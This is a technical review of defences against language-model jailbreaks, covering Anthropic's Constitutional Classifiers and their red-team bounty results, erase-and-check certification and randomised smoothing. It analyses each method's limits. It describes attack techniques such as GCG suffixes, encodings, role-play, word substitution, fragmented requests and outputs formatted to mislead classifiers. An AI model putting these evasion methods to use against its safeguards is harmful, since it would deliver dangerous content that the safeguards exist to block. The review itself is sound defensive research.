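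One classifier checks the request. Another scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 if harmful, 0 if not), the loss for the output classifier is

L = λL_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T,

where p_t is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes most. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier close to a working language model. As training proceeds, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace p_t with the highest estimate so far, because in use the classifier can't take back a decision to stop an answer.

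About 183 people actively tried to jailbreak a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours in total and submitted 113 jailbreaks. None worked on all ten questions, though nine worked on more than six.

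The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it useless as a product. The test showed that a detector could resist skilled attackers if its operator ignored how often it refused harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts to see what each layer contributed. The ASR was about 16% on a model without safety training and 14% on the safety-trained one. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get past the classifiers, which probably explains why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers.

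An improved version used smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless content. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the ASR on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the system used 23.7% more compute.

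These results may somewhat overstate how well the defence works. Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their own jailbreak dataset while limiting false alarms. The low refusal figure also applies only to a constitution about chemical weapons. With the broader constitution from the bounty, the improved method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%.

A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. For the first five days, nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. In the last two days four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, the 339 participants who had passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours trying. The most successful methods included encodings, role-play and substituting harmless words for dangerous ones. Anthropic notes that participants could use an automatic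 grader to see what worked, and that the company left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do if a real service were under attack.

### Repairs after the breaches

Further testing at Anthropic uncovered two more general weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that split a request into harmless-looking fragments, and attacks that make the model answer in terms that make sense only alongside the request. A classifier that sees only the answer may be unable to recognise the harm.

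Such disguises often make the model less capable, so it helps to force attackers to use them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces capability even less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request. To reduce computation, they then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it and passed on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, a linear probe on the guarded model's activations does the first screening. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system judges those conversations by a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

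The probe needs a special loss because each training label applies to a whole conversation, while the probe has to make a judgement at every token. If z_t is its score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the loss is

L = Σ w_t BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t proportional to exp(z_t/τ).

A harmless conversation and a harmful one can begin with the same words. If all tokens had equal weight, training would push the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. These weights concentrate on tokens with high scores, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and be penalised only slightly. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is still penalised heavily. The setting τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate.

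Probes also take little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

In the table, a breach means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Compute is relative to the system with separate input and output classifiers.

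| System | Breaches found | Test queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found few breaches. At the oldest system's breach rate, they would find 3.7 breaches on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. The testers' skill and incentives may also have differed between rounds.

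Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% from 2025 as the baseline. The drop is only about a third if the baseline is the 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The bounty for the two-stage system had not produced one either, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system with considerable effort and automated tools, which is a reason for caution about the final system's result.

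### Separate layers and shared blind spots

The best argument for combining these defences is that each catches failures the others miss. If A and B are two detectors, then

Pr(both miss) = Pr(A misses) × Pr(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still do. The case for layering detectors therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, which researchers can measure.

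Some measurements are encouraging. On about 7,000 conversations from human testers, Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than a probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's. Averaging the probe with a small text classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers. They chose the weights for these averages using the test data, which favours every combination, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

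However, different layers can still fail on the same prompt. Wang and colleagues adapted their handwritten question to each of seven commercial models, and every model gave dangerous answers in at least 20% of attempts. Four of the five existing classifiers they tested also did badly on it. To block all the harmful answers, these classifiers would have had to refuse between 6% and 96% of ordinary requests. The safety-trained models and most of the classifiers apparently shared a weakness, perhaps because their training data contained little text of that kind.

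The fifth classifier, which used the more capable GPT-4o, caught every harmful answer to that question while refusing 0.24% of ordinary requests. But it failed completely against a prompt that made the model format its answer to mislead the classifier. These results partly support both sides, because the stronger classifier avoided a weakness that the others shared but had a serious one of its own.

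Anthropic's layers may share a weakness in their training data. In the experiments on combining detectors, the probe and the text classifiers were trained on the same synthetic conversations, and the probe's labels came from another Constitutional Classifier. If the constitution omits a type of harm, all of them could miss it. The lower agreement between their scores shows that they make different mistakes on attacks people have already tried, but they may not do so on new ones.

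Supporters can reply that developers will retrain the system after each breach. The exchange classifier, for example, was developed in response to two weaknesses that testers had found. But repairs may not fix every weakness. Wang and colleagues built their own classifier, which judged the request and answer together, and improved its instructions after volunteers found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts. It then withstood four of their five kinds of attack, but one of 321 existing jailbreak prompts still beat it consistently. Further changes either worsened the classifier's performance or left it no more robust overall.

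Operators can also make a system safer by blocking more. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it set the cyber classifiers with a wide margin and they will continue to block some harmless uses. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Outside researchers continue to look for general jailbreak methods, and in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for making universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

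The operator also has to find out about a breach before retraining against it. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, which could expose a long search for a jailbreak in progress. This would be much less likely to catch someone who developed a prompt on another model and succeeded with it on the first try.

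## The case for certified detection by erasing tokens

Developers who retrain a detector after each breach are always responding to an attack that has already worked. Proponents of certification see this as the basic weakness of empirical defences. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of perplexity filters, which newer attacks called AutoDAN bypassed with adversarial text that resembled ordinary language. Researchers in computer vision had likewise repeatedly broken published defences with stronger attacks. A proof would end this cycle for the attacks it covers.

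Researchers had already developed certified defences for images and adapted some to text. Most assume the attacker makes only small changes that a person won't notice, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Someone attacking a chatbot doesn't need to hide the changes, and a GCG suffix can be longer than the request it follows. Kumar and colleagues therefore wanted a guarantee against attacks that add a lot of text but leave the original request intact.

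### Deleting tokens and checking the rest

Their procedure, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, which can be any program that labels a text harmful or harmless. The operator chooses d, the largest number of tokens to delete. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder.
3. Keep deleting and checking until d tokens are gone.
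4. Flag the prompt if the filter labelled any of these d + 1 texts harmful.

Suppose an attacker adds six nonsense tokens to the end of a harmful request of 15 tokens, and d is 10. The filter may misclassify the full prompt and the first five remainders, which still contain some of the nonsense. But the sixth remainder is the original request. The defender doesn't need to know where the request ends, because the procedure tries every possible ending within its limit.

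Write P for the harmful request, α for the suffix and |α| for the suffix's length in tokens. The theorem is

Pr(erase-and-check flags P + α) ≥ Pr(the filter flags P), for every α with |α| ≤ d.

This holds because the procedure tries every number of deletions from 0 to d, so one of its checks comes after exactly |α| deletions, when only P remains. If the filter flags P, the procedure flags the whole prompt, however the filter labels the other texts. The procedure therefore flags P + α at least as often as the filter flags P. Averaging both sides over a set of harmful requests gives the paper's theorem.

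The proof depends only on the suffix's length, so it holds for fluent English as well as for nonsense.

The guarantee also depends on the rule that a single flag is enough. Many certificates in computer vision use a majority vote over altered copies of the input, and Kumar and colleagues show that voting would do worse here. If the filter flags s of the checked texts when there is no suffix, a vote can certify suffixes of at most

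min(s − 1, ⌊d/2⌋)

tokens. With d = 20, that is 10 tokens at best, half of what erase-and-check covers. The reason is that many of the checked texts still contain part of the suffix, and in the worst case the filter labels all of those harmless and they win the vote. Erase-and-check can ignore them because the attacker only wants a harmful prompt to look harmless. Kumar and colleagues see little point in the opposite attack, since users gain nothing by getting their own harmless requests refused.

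### What the certificate covers

The filter's accuracy on bare requests is a lower bound on the procedure's accuracy under attack, so researchers can measure this "certified accuracy" without creating any attacks. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, instructing it to classify each text, it flagged 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests. They also trained DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, on 400 of those requests and 400 harmless prompts. On the remaining 120 AdvBench requests, the paper reports 100% accuracy and the project's code repository, *certified llm safety*, lists 99%, a difference that one missed request would account for.

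Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter, and every harmful prompt with a 20-token suffix got past it. With erase-and-check and d = 20, these suffixes cannot push the detection rate below the filter's accuracy on the same prompts without suffixes.

However, only the protection against suffixes is proven. The 92% and 99% are measurements that depend on the test set. Even a filter that caught all 120 test requests could still miss up to about 2.5% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The test was probably also easy for DistilBERT, because AdvBench contains near-duplicates and some test requests likely resembled training examples.

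The certificate therefore covers only harmful requests that a given filter already recognises without adversarial tokens. It gives no guarantee for the 8% that Llama 2 missed, or for requests that the attacker rewrites, since deleting tokens cannot then restore the original wording. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that a semantic attack may leave nothing to erase.

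If the operator blocks every flagged prompt, only a missed prompt can lead to a harmful answer, so the miss rate limits how often the covered attacks can succeed. But the theorem doesn't limit how harmful the answers to missed prompts can be, and it doesn't help if a request that looks harmless gets a dangerous reply.

Llama 2's labels vary from one run to the next, so an attacker may also get a prompt through by resending it. Its 92% is an average over many runs and applies to a single attempt. Resending doesn't help against DistilBERT, which always gives the same text the same label.

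### Suffixes, insertions and infusions

Kumar and colleagues also cover attackers who add tokens in other places. In insertion mode, the attacker can put one continuous block of up to d tokens anywhere in the request, and the procedure tries deleting every continuous block up to that length. In infusion mode, the attacker can scatter up to d tokens throughout the request, and the procedure tries deleting every set of up to d tokens. The same proof applies because one of the deletions always removes exactly what the attacker added.

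The certified accuracy is also the same in every mode and for every d, since it depends only on the bare requests. What grows is the number of checks. For a prompt of n tokens, counting the check on the whole prompt, the numbers are

- suffix: 1 + d
- insertion: 1 + n + (n − 1) + … + (n − d + 1)
- infusion: C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. The second column of results below is for a prompt of 35 tokens, about the length of an average AdvBench request with a 20-token suffix.

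| Mode | 20 tokens, up to 3 erased | 35 tokens, up to 20 erased |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 4 | 21 |
| Insertion | 58 | 511 |
| Infusion | 1,351 | about 29 billion |

The experiments reflect these computing demands. With the Llama 2 filter, Kumar and colleagues erased up to 30 tokens in suffix mode, which took an average of at most 1.5 seconds per prompt on one data-centre processor. They stopped at 12 tokens in insertion mode and 3 in infusion mode. DistilBERT was up to 40 times faster in insertion mode, which let them erase blocks of up to 30 tokens in less than half a second per prompt.

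The limit of 3 tokens in infusion mode was less of a problem because Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens in this way. They classed GCG and AutoDAN as suffix or insertion attacks. The procedure also extends to attacks that insert several separate blocks, but allowing two blocks instead of one roughly squares the number of checks.

### False alarms on harmless prompts

Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent. Over the 21 checks of suffix mode with d = 20, the chance of at least one false alarm is

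1 − 0.99^21 ≈ 19%.

Over 1,351 checks, the procedure would flag practically every harmless prompt.

The error rate can exceed 1%. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection on encrypted prompts, Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%) when it checked each prompt once, without erasing tokens. At that rate, 21 independent checks per prompt would produce false alarms on about 32% of harmless prompts.

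Real checks are not independent, though. Each remainder in suffix mode differs from the previous one by a single token, so a filter that correctly passes one will usually pass the next. Most fragments of a harmless prompt are also harmless. If the errors always coincided, 21 checks would raise no more false alarms than one.

But erasing tokens can also cause errors that checking the whole prompt would not. For example, deleting the last few tokens turns "How do I steal second base?" into "How do I steal". In the other two modes, the procedure can delete the word "not" from a question about how not to start a kitchen fire.

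Kumar and colleagues measured the combined effect on harmless prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged about 6% of 520 prompts, and the DistilBERT version about 2% of its 120 test prompts. In insertion mode, a DistilBERT filter trained for that mode kept false alarms below 1% with blocks of up to 30 tokens. These rates are far lower than they would be if each check had an independent 1% chance of error.

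Training explains part of DistilBERT's advantage. Kumar and colleagues added erased versions of harmless prompts to its training data and labelled them harmless, so it would learn to pass incomplete text. They did not add erased versions of harmful requests, because a fragment of one may no longer be harmful. They instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a text was unclear, or too short and incomplete.

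False alarms would probably be more common on a public chatbot than in these tests. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts after a request for "safe and useful" ones, and the published examples concern subjects such as solar energy and Halloween, which hardly resemble harmful requests. The choice of prompts seems to matter, since Llama Guard wrongly rejected 1.37% of a set of ordinary instructions but 2.20% of a set designed to provoke over-refusal.

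The prompts in Kumar and colleagues' test were also short, with an average of about 15 tokens and a maximum of 33. Many had fewer than 20 tokens to delete, so the procedure ran out of text before making all 21 checks that a longer message would go through.

Even a 2% rate would be hard for a large service to accept. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic refused 0.05% of real traffic, although it covered a narrower range of harms and had no certificate.

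### Faster versions without the certificate

An operator who can't run every check can test only some of the possible deletions. Kumar and colleagues propose three ways to do this, but all three lose the certified guarantee because they may skip the one deletion that restores the bare harmful request.

RandEC checks the whole prompt and a random sample of the remainders. With d = 20 and a fifth of the remainders, it makes 5 checks instead of 21 and still detected more than 90% of the harmful prompts with GCG suffixes. For a 20-token suffix, the chance of sampling the exact bare request is one in five, so the filter must often have flagged remainders that still contained some of the suffix. An attacker could look for a suffix that still evades the filter when partly erased. In the worst case, detection would fall to about a fifth of the filter's accuracy on bare requests, and a few attempts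 would probably be enough to get through.

GreedyEC tries deleting each token in turn and keeps the deletion that most increases the filter's harmfulness score, then repeats this on the shorter prompt for a fixed number of rounds. Six rounds on a 35-token prompt take about 195 checks, compared with billions for a full search in infusion mode. But GreedyEC can fail when exposing the request takes several deletions and none of them raises the score much alone. It also requires a filter that outputs a score as well as a label.

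GradEC replaces the choice between keeping and deleting a token with a number m_i between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). It multiplies the filter's internal representation of each token by m_i, then uses gradients to minimise

Loss(filter's output, harmful) + (λ/n) Σ (1 − m_i)².

The first term is small when the filter labels the altered prompt harmful. The second discourages unnecessary deletions, and λ sets how strongly. After each step, the procedure rounds the numbers to 0 or 1 and runs the filter on the tokens that remain. After six steps, GradEC detected more than 90% of the GCG prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of harmless ones. It took under 0.05 seconds per prompt. GradEC requires access to the filter's gradients, and the search may settle on the wrong deletions.

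The suffixes in these tests targeted the DistilBERT filter alone, without erasing, so the detection rates above 90% don't show how RandEC or GradEC would perform against suffixes optimised to survive the way each method chooses deletions. The full procedure needs no such test for suffixes of up to d tokens, because its certificate covers them all. With a filter as small as DistilBERT, its 21 checks in suffix mode take so little compute that an operator has little reason to give up the certificate.

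## The case for certified smoothing by random changes to the prompt

Randomised smoothing relies on a majority vote, whereas erase-and-check flags a prompt after a single positive check. The operator makes several copies of a prompt, changes each one at random, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority result. An attacker who has tuned a prompt character by character can't know which characters will stay unchanged, and under some conditions there is a provable limit on how far the attack can shift the vote.

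### From noisy images to noisy prompts

The method comes from image classification, where tiny changes to pixels can make a classifier mislabel a picture. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and the most common label wins. Two similar pictures produce similar collections of noisy copies, so their votes cannot differ by much. If p(x) is the share of copies of image x that get the right label, and ρ is the overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of an attacked image x′, then

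p(x′) ≥ p(x) − (1 − ρ).

Suppose 90% of the original's copies get the label "cat" and the overlap ρ is 70%. The attacker can lower that share by at most 30 percentage points, so "cat" keeps a majority of at least 60%. This guarantee holds for any classifier and any attack, but only for changes small enough to keep ρ high. Cohen and colleagues use a tighter bound based on the shape of the noise.

A pixel can be made slightly darker, but a word cannot be changed by a small amount, so text needs a different kind of random change. According to *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Levine and Feizi deleted random pixels from images instead of adding noise, and Zeng and colleagues then adapted this to sentences by replacing random words with a mask symbol. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) applied masking to large language models.

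A vote also needs labels, but a chatbot writes free text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues solve this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* by first sorting each answer into a category, such as harmful or harmless. Smoothing defences against jailbreaks need a similar step, so their certificates are only as reliable as this sorting.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) started from the observation that GCG suffixes worked only in almost exactly the form the search had found. Replacing a random tenth of a suffix's characters reduced the attack success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama-2.

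SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt because it has no information about where an adversarial suffix begins, or whether there is one. It makes N copies of the prompt and alters a share q of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing ones for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are judged harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns an answer that was not judged harmful, so a tie counts as a successful defence.

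Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna and about half with Llama-2. With character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt, both attack success rates (ASRs) fell below 1%. With only two copies and a tenth of the characters swapped, the ASR was 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama-2. Against PAIR, the defence halved the ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

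Smoothing requires more computation because the model has to answer N prompts instead of one, although Robey and colleagues point out that 20 answers are far fewer than the queries GCG uses to make a suffix. Smoothing also lowers answer quality. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of characters with 20 copies lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Changing more characters did more damage. At 20%, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges count that reply as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal.

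They also propose a variant that answers the original prompt instead of a damaged copy, which they report removes the loss on an instruction-following test. As printed, the rule answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. Damaged copies of a GCG attack would usually not produce a jailbreak, so the system would then answer the intact attack. The paper reports similar robustness for the variant, so the printed description is probably wrong.

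### The k-unstable assumption

Unlike the certificate for images, the certificate for SmoothLLM assumes something about the attack, namely that its suffix is k-unstable. This means that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. If k is 5, changing any five characters stops the attack, but changing four or fewer never does.

Under this assumption, the chance that one altered copy resists the attack follows from counting. Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let SmoothLLM swap M characters in each copy. The chance that exactly i of the M positions lie in the suffix is

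C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding this up for every i from k upwards gives α, the chance that a copy resists. (The full formula also allows for a swap that happens to draw the same character again.) The copies are independent, so the chance that the vote succeeds is the chance that at least half of them resist:

Pr(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

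With 10 copies, the vote succeeds about 95.3% of the time when α = 0.7 but only about 15.0% of the time when α = 0.3, which is worse than a single altered copy. With 20 copies, the two figures become 98.3% and 4.8%. Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, so adding copies also makes a strong attack more reliable.

The value of k therefore matters a great deal. The table applies the formula to a prompt of 168 characters with a 95-character suffix, the average lengths for the Llama-2 prompts in the paper.

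| Changes needed to stop the attack (k) | One copy, 5% swapped | Vote of 10, 5% swapped | One copy, 10% swapped | Vote of 10, 10% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 62% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 78.0% | 99.0% |

Swapping 5% of the prompt changes eight characters. If k is 8, all eight would have to land in the suffix to break the attack, which almost never happens. Swapping 16 characters solves the problem here but does more damage to ordinary prompts. An operator can choose q and N, but k depends on the attack and can't be known for a suffix nobody has seen yet.

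Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive version of GCG. Because GCG cannot compute gradients through random character changes, they optimised suffixes against a substitute that smooths over tokens, then tried them on SmoothLLM. The suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG ones. This is mildly reassuring, but an attack optimised against a substitute may be much weaker than the best attack on the real defence.

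### Allowing some copies to stay harmful

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the attack success rate declines gradually as more changes are made to the suffix, and levels off above zero. If real suffixes were k-unstable, the rate would drop to zero at k changes and stay there. The paper replaces k-instability with a weaker assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changes in the suffix produces a harmful answer with probability at most ε. The original assumption is roughly the case ε = 0.

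The chance that one copy resists now has the lower bound

α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr(the suffix receives k or more changes).

It is a lower bound because it counts all copies with fewer than k changes as failures, although some of them will also resist. If a copy receives k or more changes with probability 0.875, ε = 0.2 lowers the guaranteed chance from 0.875 to 0.7. With 10 copies, the guarantee for the vote falls from about 99.9% to 95.3%. Once ε passes 0.43, the guaranteed chance drops below one half and adding copies no longer improves the guarantee for the vote.

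The proof takes ε as given, so somebody has to measure it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra took 500 harmful requests, made GCG and PAIR prompts for them, and tested these on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. They changed a growing number of characters, by swaps or by patches, and fitted the curve

ASR(k) = a·e^(−bk) + c

to the results for each combination. Here c is the success rate that remains however many characters change. For GCG on Llama-2 with swaps, the fit was 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. An operator who accepts ε = 0.05 can therefore set k = 6.

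Patches work less well because a patch can miss the characters that matter. The paper's fit for GCG on Llama-2 was 0.165·e^(−0.112k) + 0.043, so ε cannot go below 4.3%, and reaching 5% takes 28 changed characters. But each copy in the paper's example, a 240-character prompt with a tenth of its characters changed, has only 24 changes. PAIR's success rate generally declined more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, as expected of prompts that work through their meaning.

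In the same example, with swaps and a 100-character suffix, a copy gets six or more changes in the suffix about 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.929. The paper says 10 copies are typically enough to reach its target of 95%, but by its formula two would be enough, and 10 would give about 99.998%.

That last figure is hard to believe, because the formula applies to one suffix at a time, while the fitted curve is an average over many. If ε averages 5% because one suffix in 20 survives every change and the other 19 never do, the vote would always fail on that one suffix, and the defence would stop 95% of the suffixes however many copies it used. An attacker could keep using the one that works. A certificate for the whole group would need the distribution of ε across suffixes, especially its upper end.

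The sample also seems to include many prompts that failed even before any changes. The fitted curve for swaps gives an ASR of only about 31% at zero changes. If the curve is accurate at that point, the prompts that worked initially had about a 14% chance of still working after six changes, almost three times the assumed 5%.

The weaker assumption is still a clear improvement, because researchers can at least estimate and report k and ε. But an estimate from known GCG suffixes is empirical evidence only about those suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the random changes, and they acknowledge that the fitted values may not hold for other attacks or models.

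### Limits on the number of edited tokens

A second group of certificates requires no assumption about fragility and is closer to the original idea from image classification. The model receives copies of the prompt that each contain only a random selection of its tokens. If an attacker has edited a few tokens, many copies will contain none of the edited tokens and will be identical to copies of the unedited prompt. This gives an exact value for the overlap ρ.

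Take a prompt of n tokens, keep s of them in each copy, and let the attacker edit r. The chance that a copy contains no edited token is

ρ = C(n − r, s) / C(n, s).

In the worst case, the attacker controls the vote of every other copy. If a share p of copies voted for "refuse" before the edits, at least p − (1 − ρ) still do afterwards. With only two possible votes, refusal keeps its majority for certain if

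p > 1.5 − ρ.

The table shows what this means for a prompt of 50 tokens when each copy keeps 10.

| Edited tokens | Copies without an edit (ρ) | Vote share needed before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | over 70.0% |
| 2 | 63.7% | over 86.3% |
| 3 | 50.4% | over 99.6% |
| 4 | 39.7% | impossible |

The certificate can cover at most three edits, because an attacker who makes four controls most of the copies. Covering three requires the model to recognise a harmful request from a random fifth of its tokens almost every time. The operator also has to establish from a sample how often it does so. Even if every copy votes the same way, it takes 733 copies to show at 95% confidence that the true share of such votes is above 99.6%.

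An operator could cover more edits by requiring less than a majority of the votes for a refusal. If a tenth of the votes were enough, the same setting could cover up to nine edits. Over-refusal would rise, for the same reason as in erase-and-check.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, described in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. The method always keeps the system prompt and chat template, which the user can't edit, and selects which tokens to keep from the user's message. It hides the rest of the message by blocking the model's attention to those tokens, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Because ordinary models do badly on such fragments, they also fine-tune the model to judge requests from incomplete text.

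In tests on Llama-3-8B, keeping 70% of the tokens reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. The reported certificates are large, with a median of eight edited tokens and an average of 14.6 for the GCG test.

These radii do not follow from the proof. The printed theorem requires the gap between the top two vote shares to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the threshold in the proof is 2(1 − ρ). The proof's threshold is correct and gives the limit of three edits in the example above. Under the printed threshold, a prompt with 61% of the vote could be certified against four edits, even though the attacker would control 60% of the copies.

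The table compares the paper's medians with the maximum its proof allows for a prompt of any length. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Most edits the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

At 70%, a single edited token appears in 70% of the copies, so no vote share can be high enough. With the 100,000 copies that Cheng and colleagues used for each certificate, even the incorrect condition would allow at most seven edits at this setting. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for accuracy on ordinary questions at the same setting. One table gives 94.1% and another gives 67.9%, although the text describes both as MMLU results.

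The low attack success rates may well be real, but they are empirical results. With the corrected formula, the method can certify robustness to a few edits only if the model sees so little of the prompt that it becomes much worse at ordinary questions. An operator could limit that loss by using the fragments only to decide whether to refuse, then giving the model the full text of each accepted prompt to answer.

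### CluCERT

Wang and colleagues try to keep the altered copies readable. CluCERT first asks a language model to shorten the text to its most important words. It then replaces a random selection of the remaining words with synonyms, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and lets only the largest group vote. Its condition for a certificate is

p_A − p_B > 2γ(1 − ρ),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels, and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 this matches Cheng and colleagues' proof, so it gives the same limit of three edits in the 50-token example. A smaller γ allows more edits, but it assumes that copies containing the attacker's words are partly stable anyway, and somebody has to justify that for attacks not yet seen.

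The overlap ρ also counts a copy as unaffected if it retains none of the attacker's words, but CluCERT replaces removed words with synonyms, so the attacker's choice of words can still influence the copy. The guarantee would need to limit that influence as well. Masking avoids this problem because the mask is the same whatever word it replaces.

The grouping step is supposed to increase the certified radius. The theorem for this claim assumes that grouping raises the correct label's share and lowers the others', which is most of what has to be proved. If an attacker's edits affect enough copies, those copies might form the largest group and exclude the clean ones.

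The reported radii are modest. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 (short texts labelled by sentiment), 3.51 on news articles sorted by topic, and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. Plain masking averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. The radii count edits to the shortened text, and a single edit to the full text could change which words the shortening step keeps. None of the three tasks involves refusing a harmful request, so the results are weak evidence of how many edits a jailbreak certificate could cover.

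### Suffixes as replacements

The overlap formula assumes that the attacker replaces tokens without changing the prompt's length, but a GCG suffix adds tokens. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) handles this by padding the prompt with a fixed number of dummy tokens. A suffix that fits into this space then counts as a set of replacements.

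Padding alone isn't enough for a useful certificate. Suppose a request has 30 tokens and the system adds 20 dummies. To certify against a full 20-token suffix by majority vote, each copy could keep only one of the 50 tokens, which is too few for anyone to recognise a harmful request. If each copy kept two, the attacker would control about 65% of the copies. Erase-and-check covers the same suffix with 21 checks, because only one of them has to detect the harmful request.

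Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing therefore adds a second kind of noise. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with similar uses usually have embeddings that are close together. The method selects a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, as Cohen and colleagues did with pixels. Its certificate depends on both how many tokens the attacker replaced and how far the replacements moved the embeddings. This should help most when an attacker swaps words for near-synonyms. The tokens in a GCG suffix need not be close to the dummy tokens they replace, so the certificate would have to tolerate large movements to cover such a suffix. The method also needs access to the embeddings, which customers of a hosted model usually lack.

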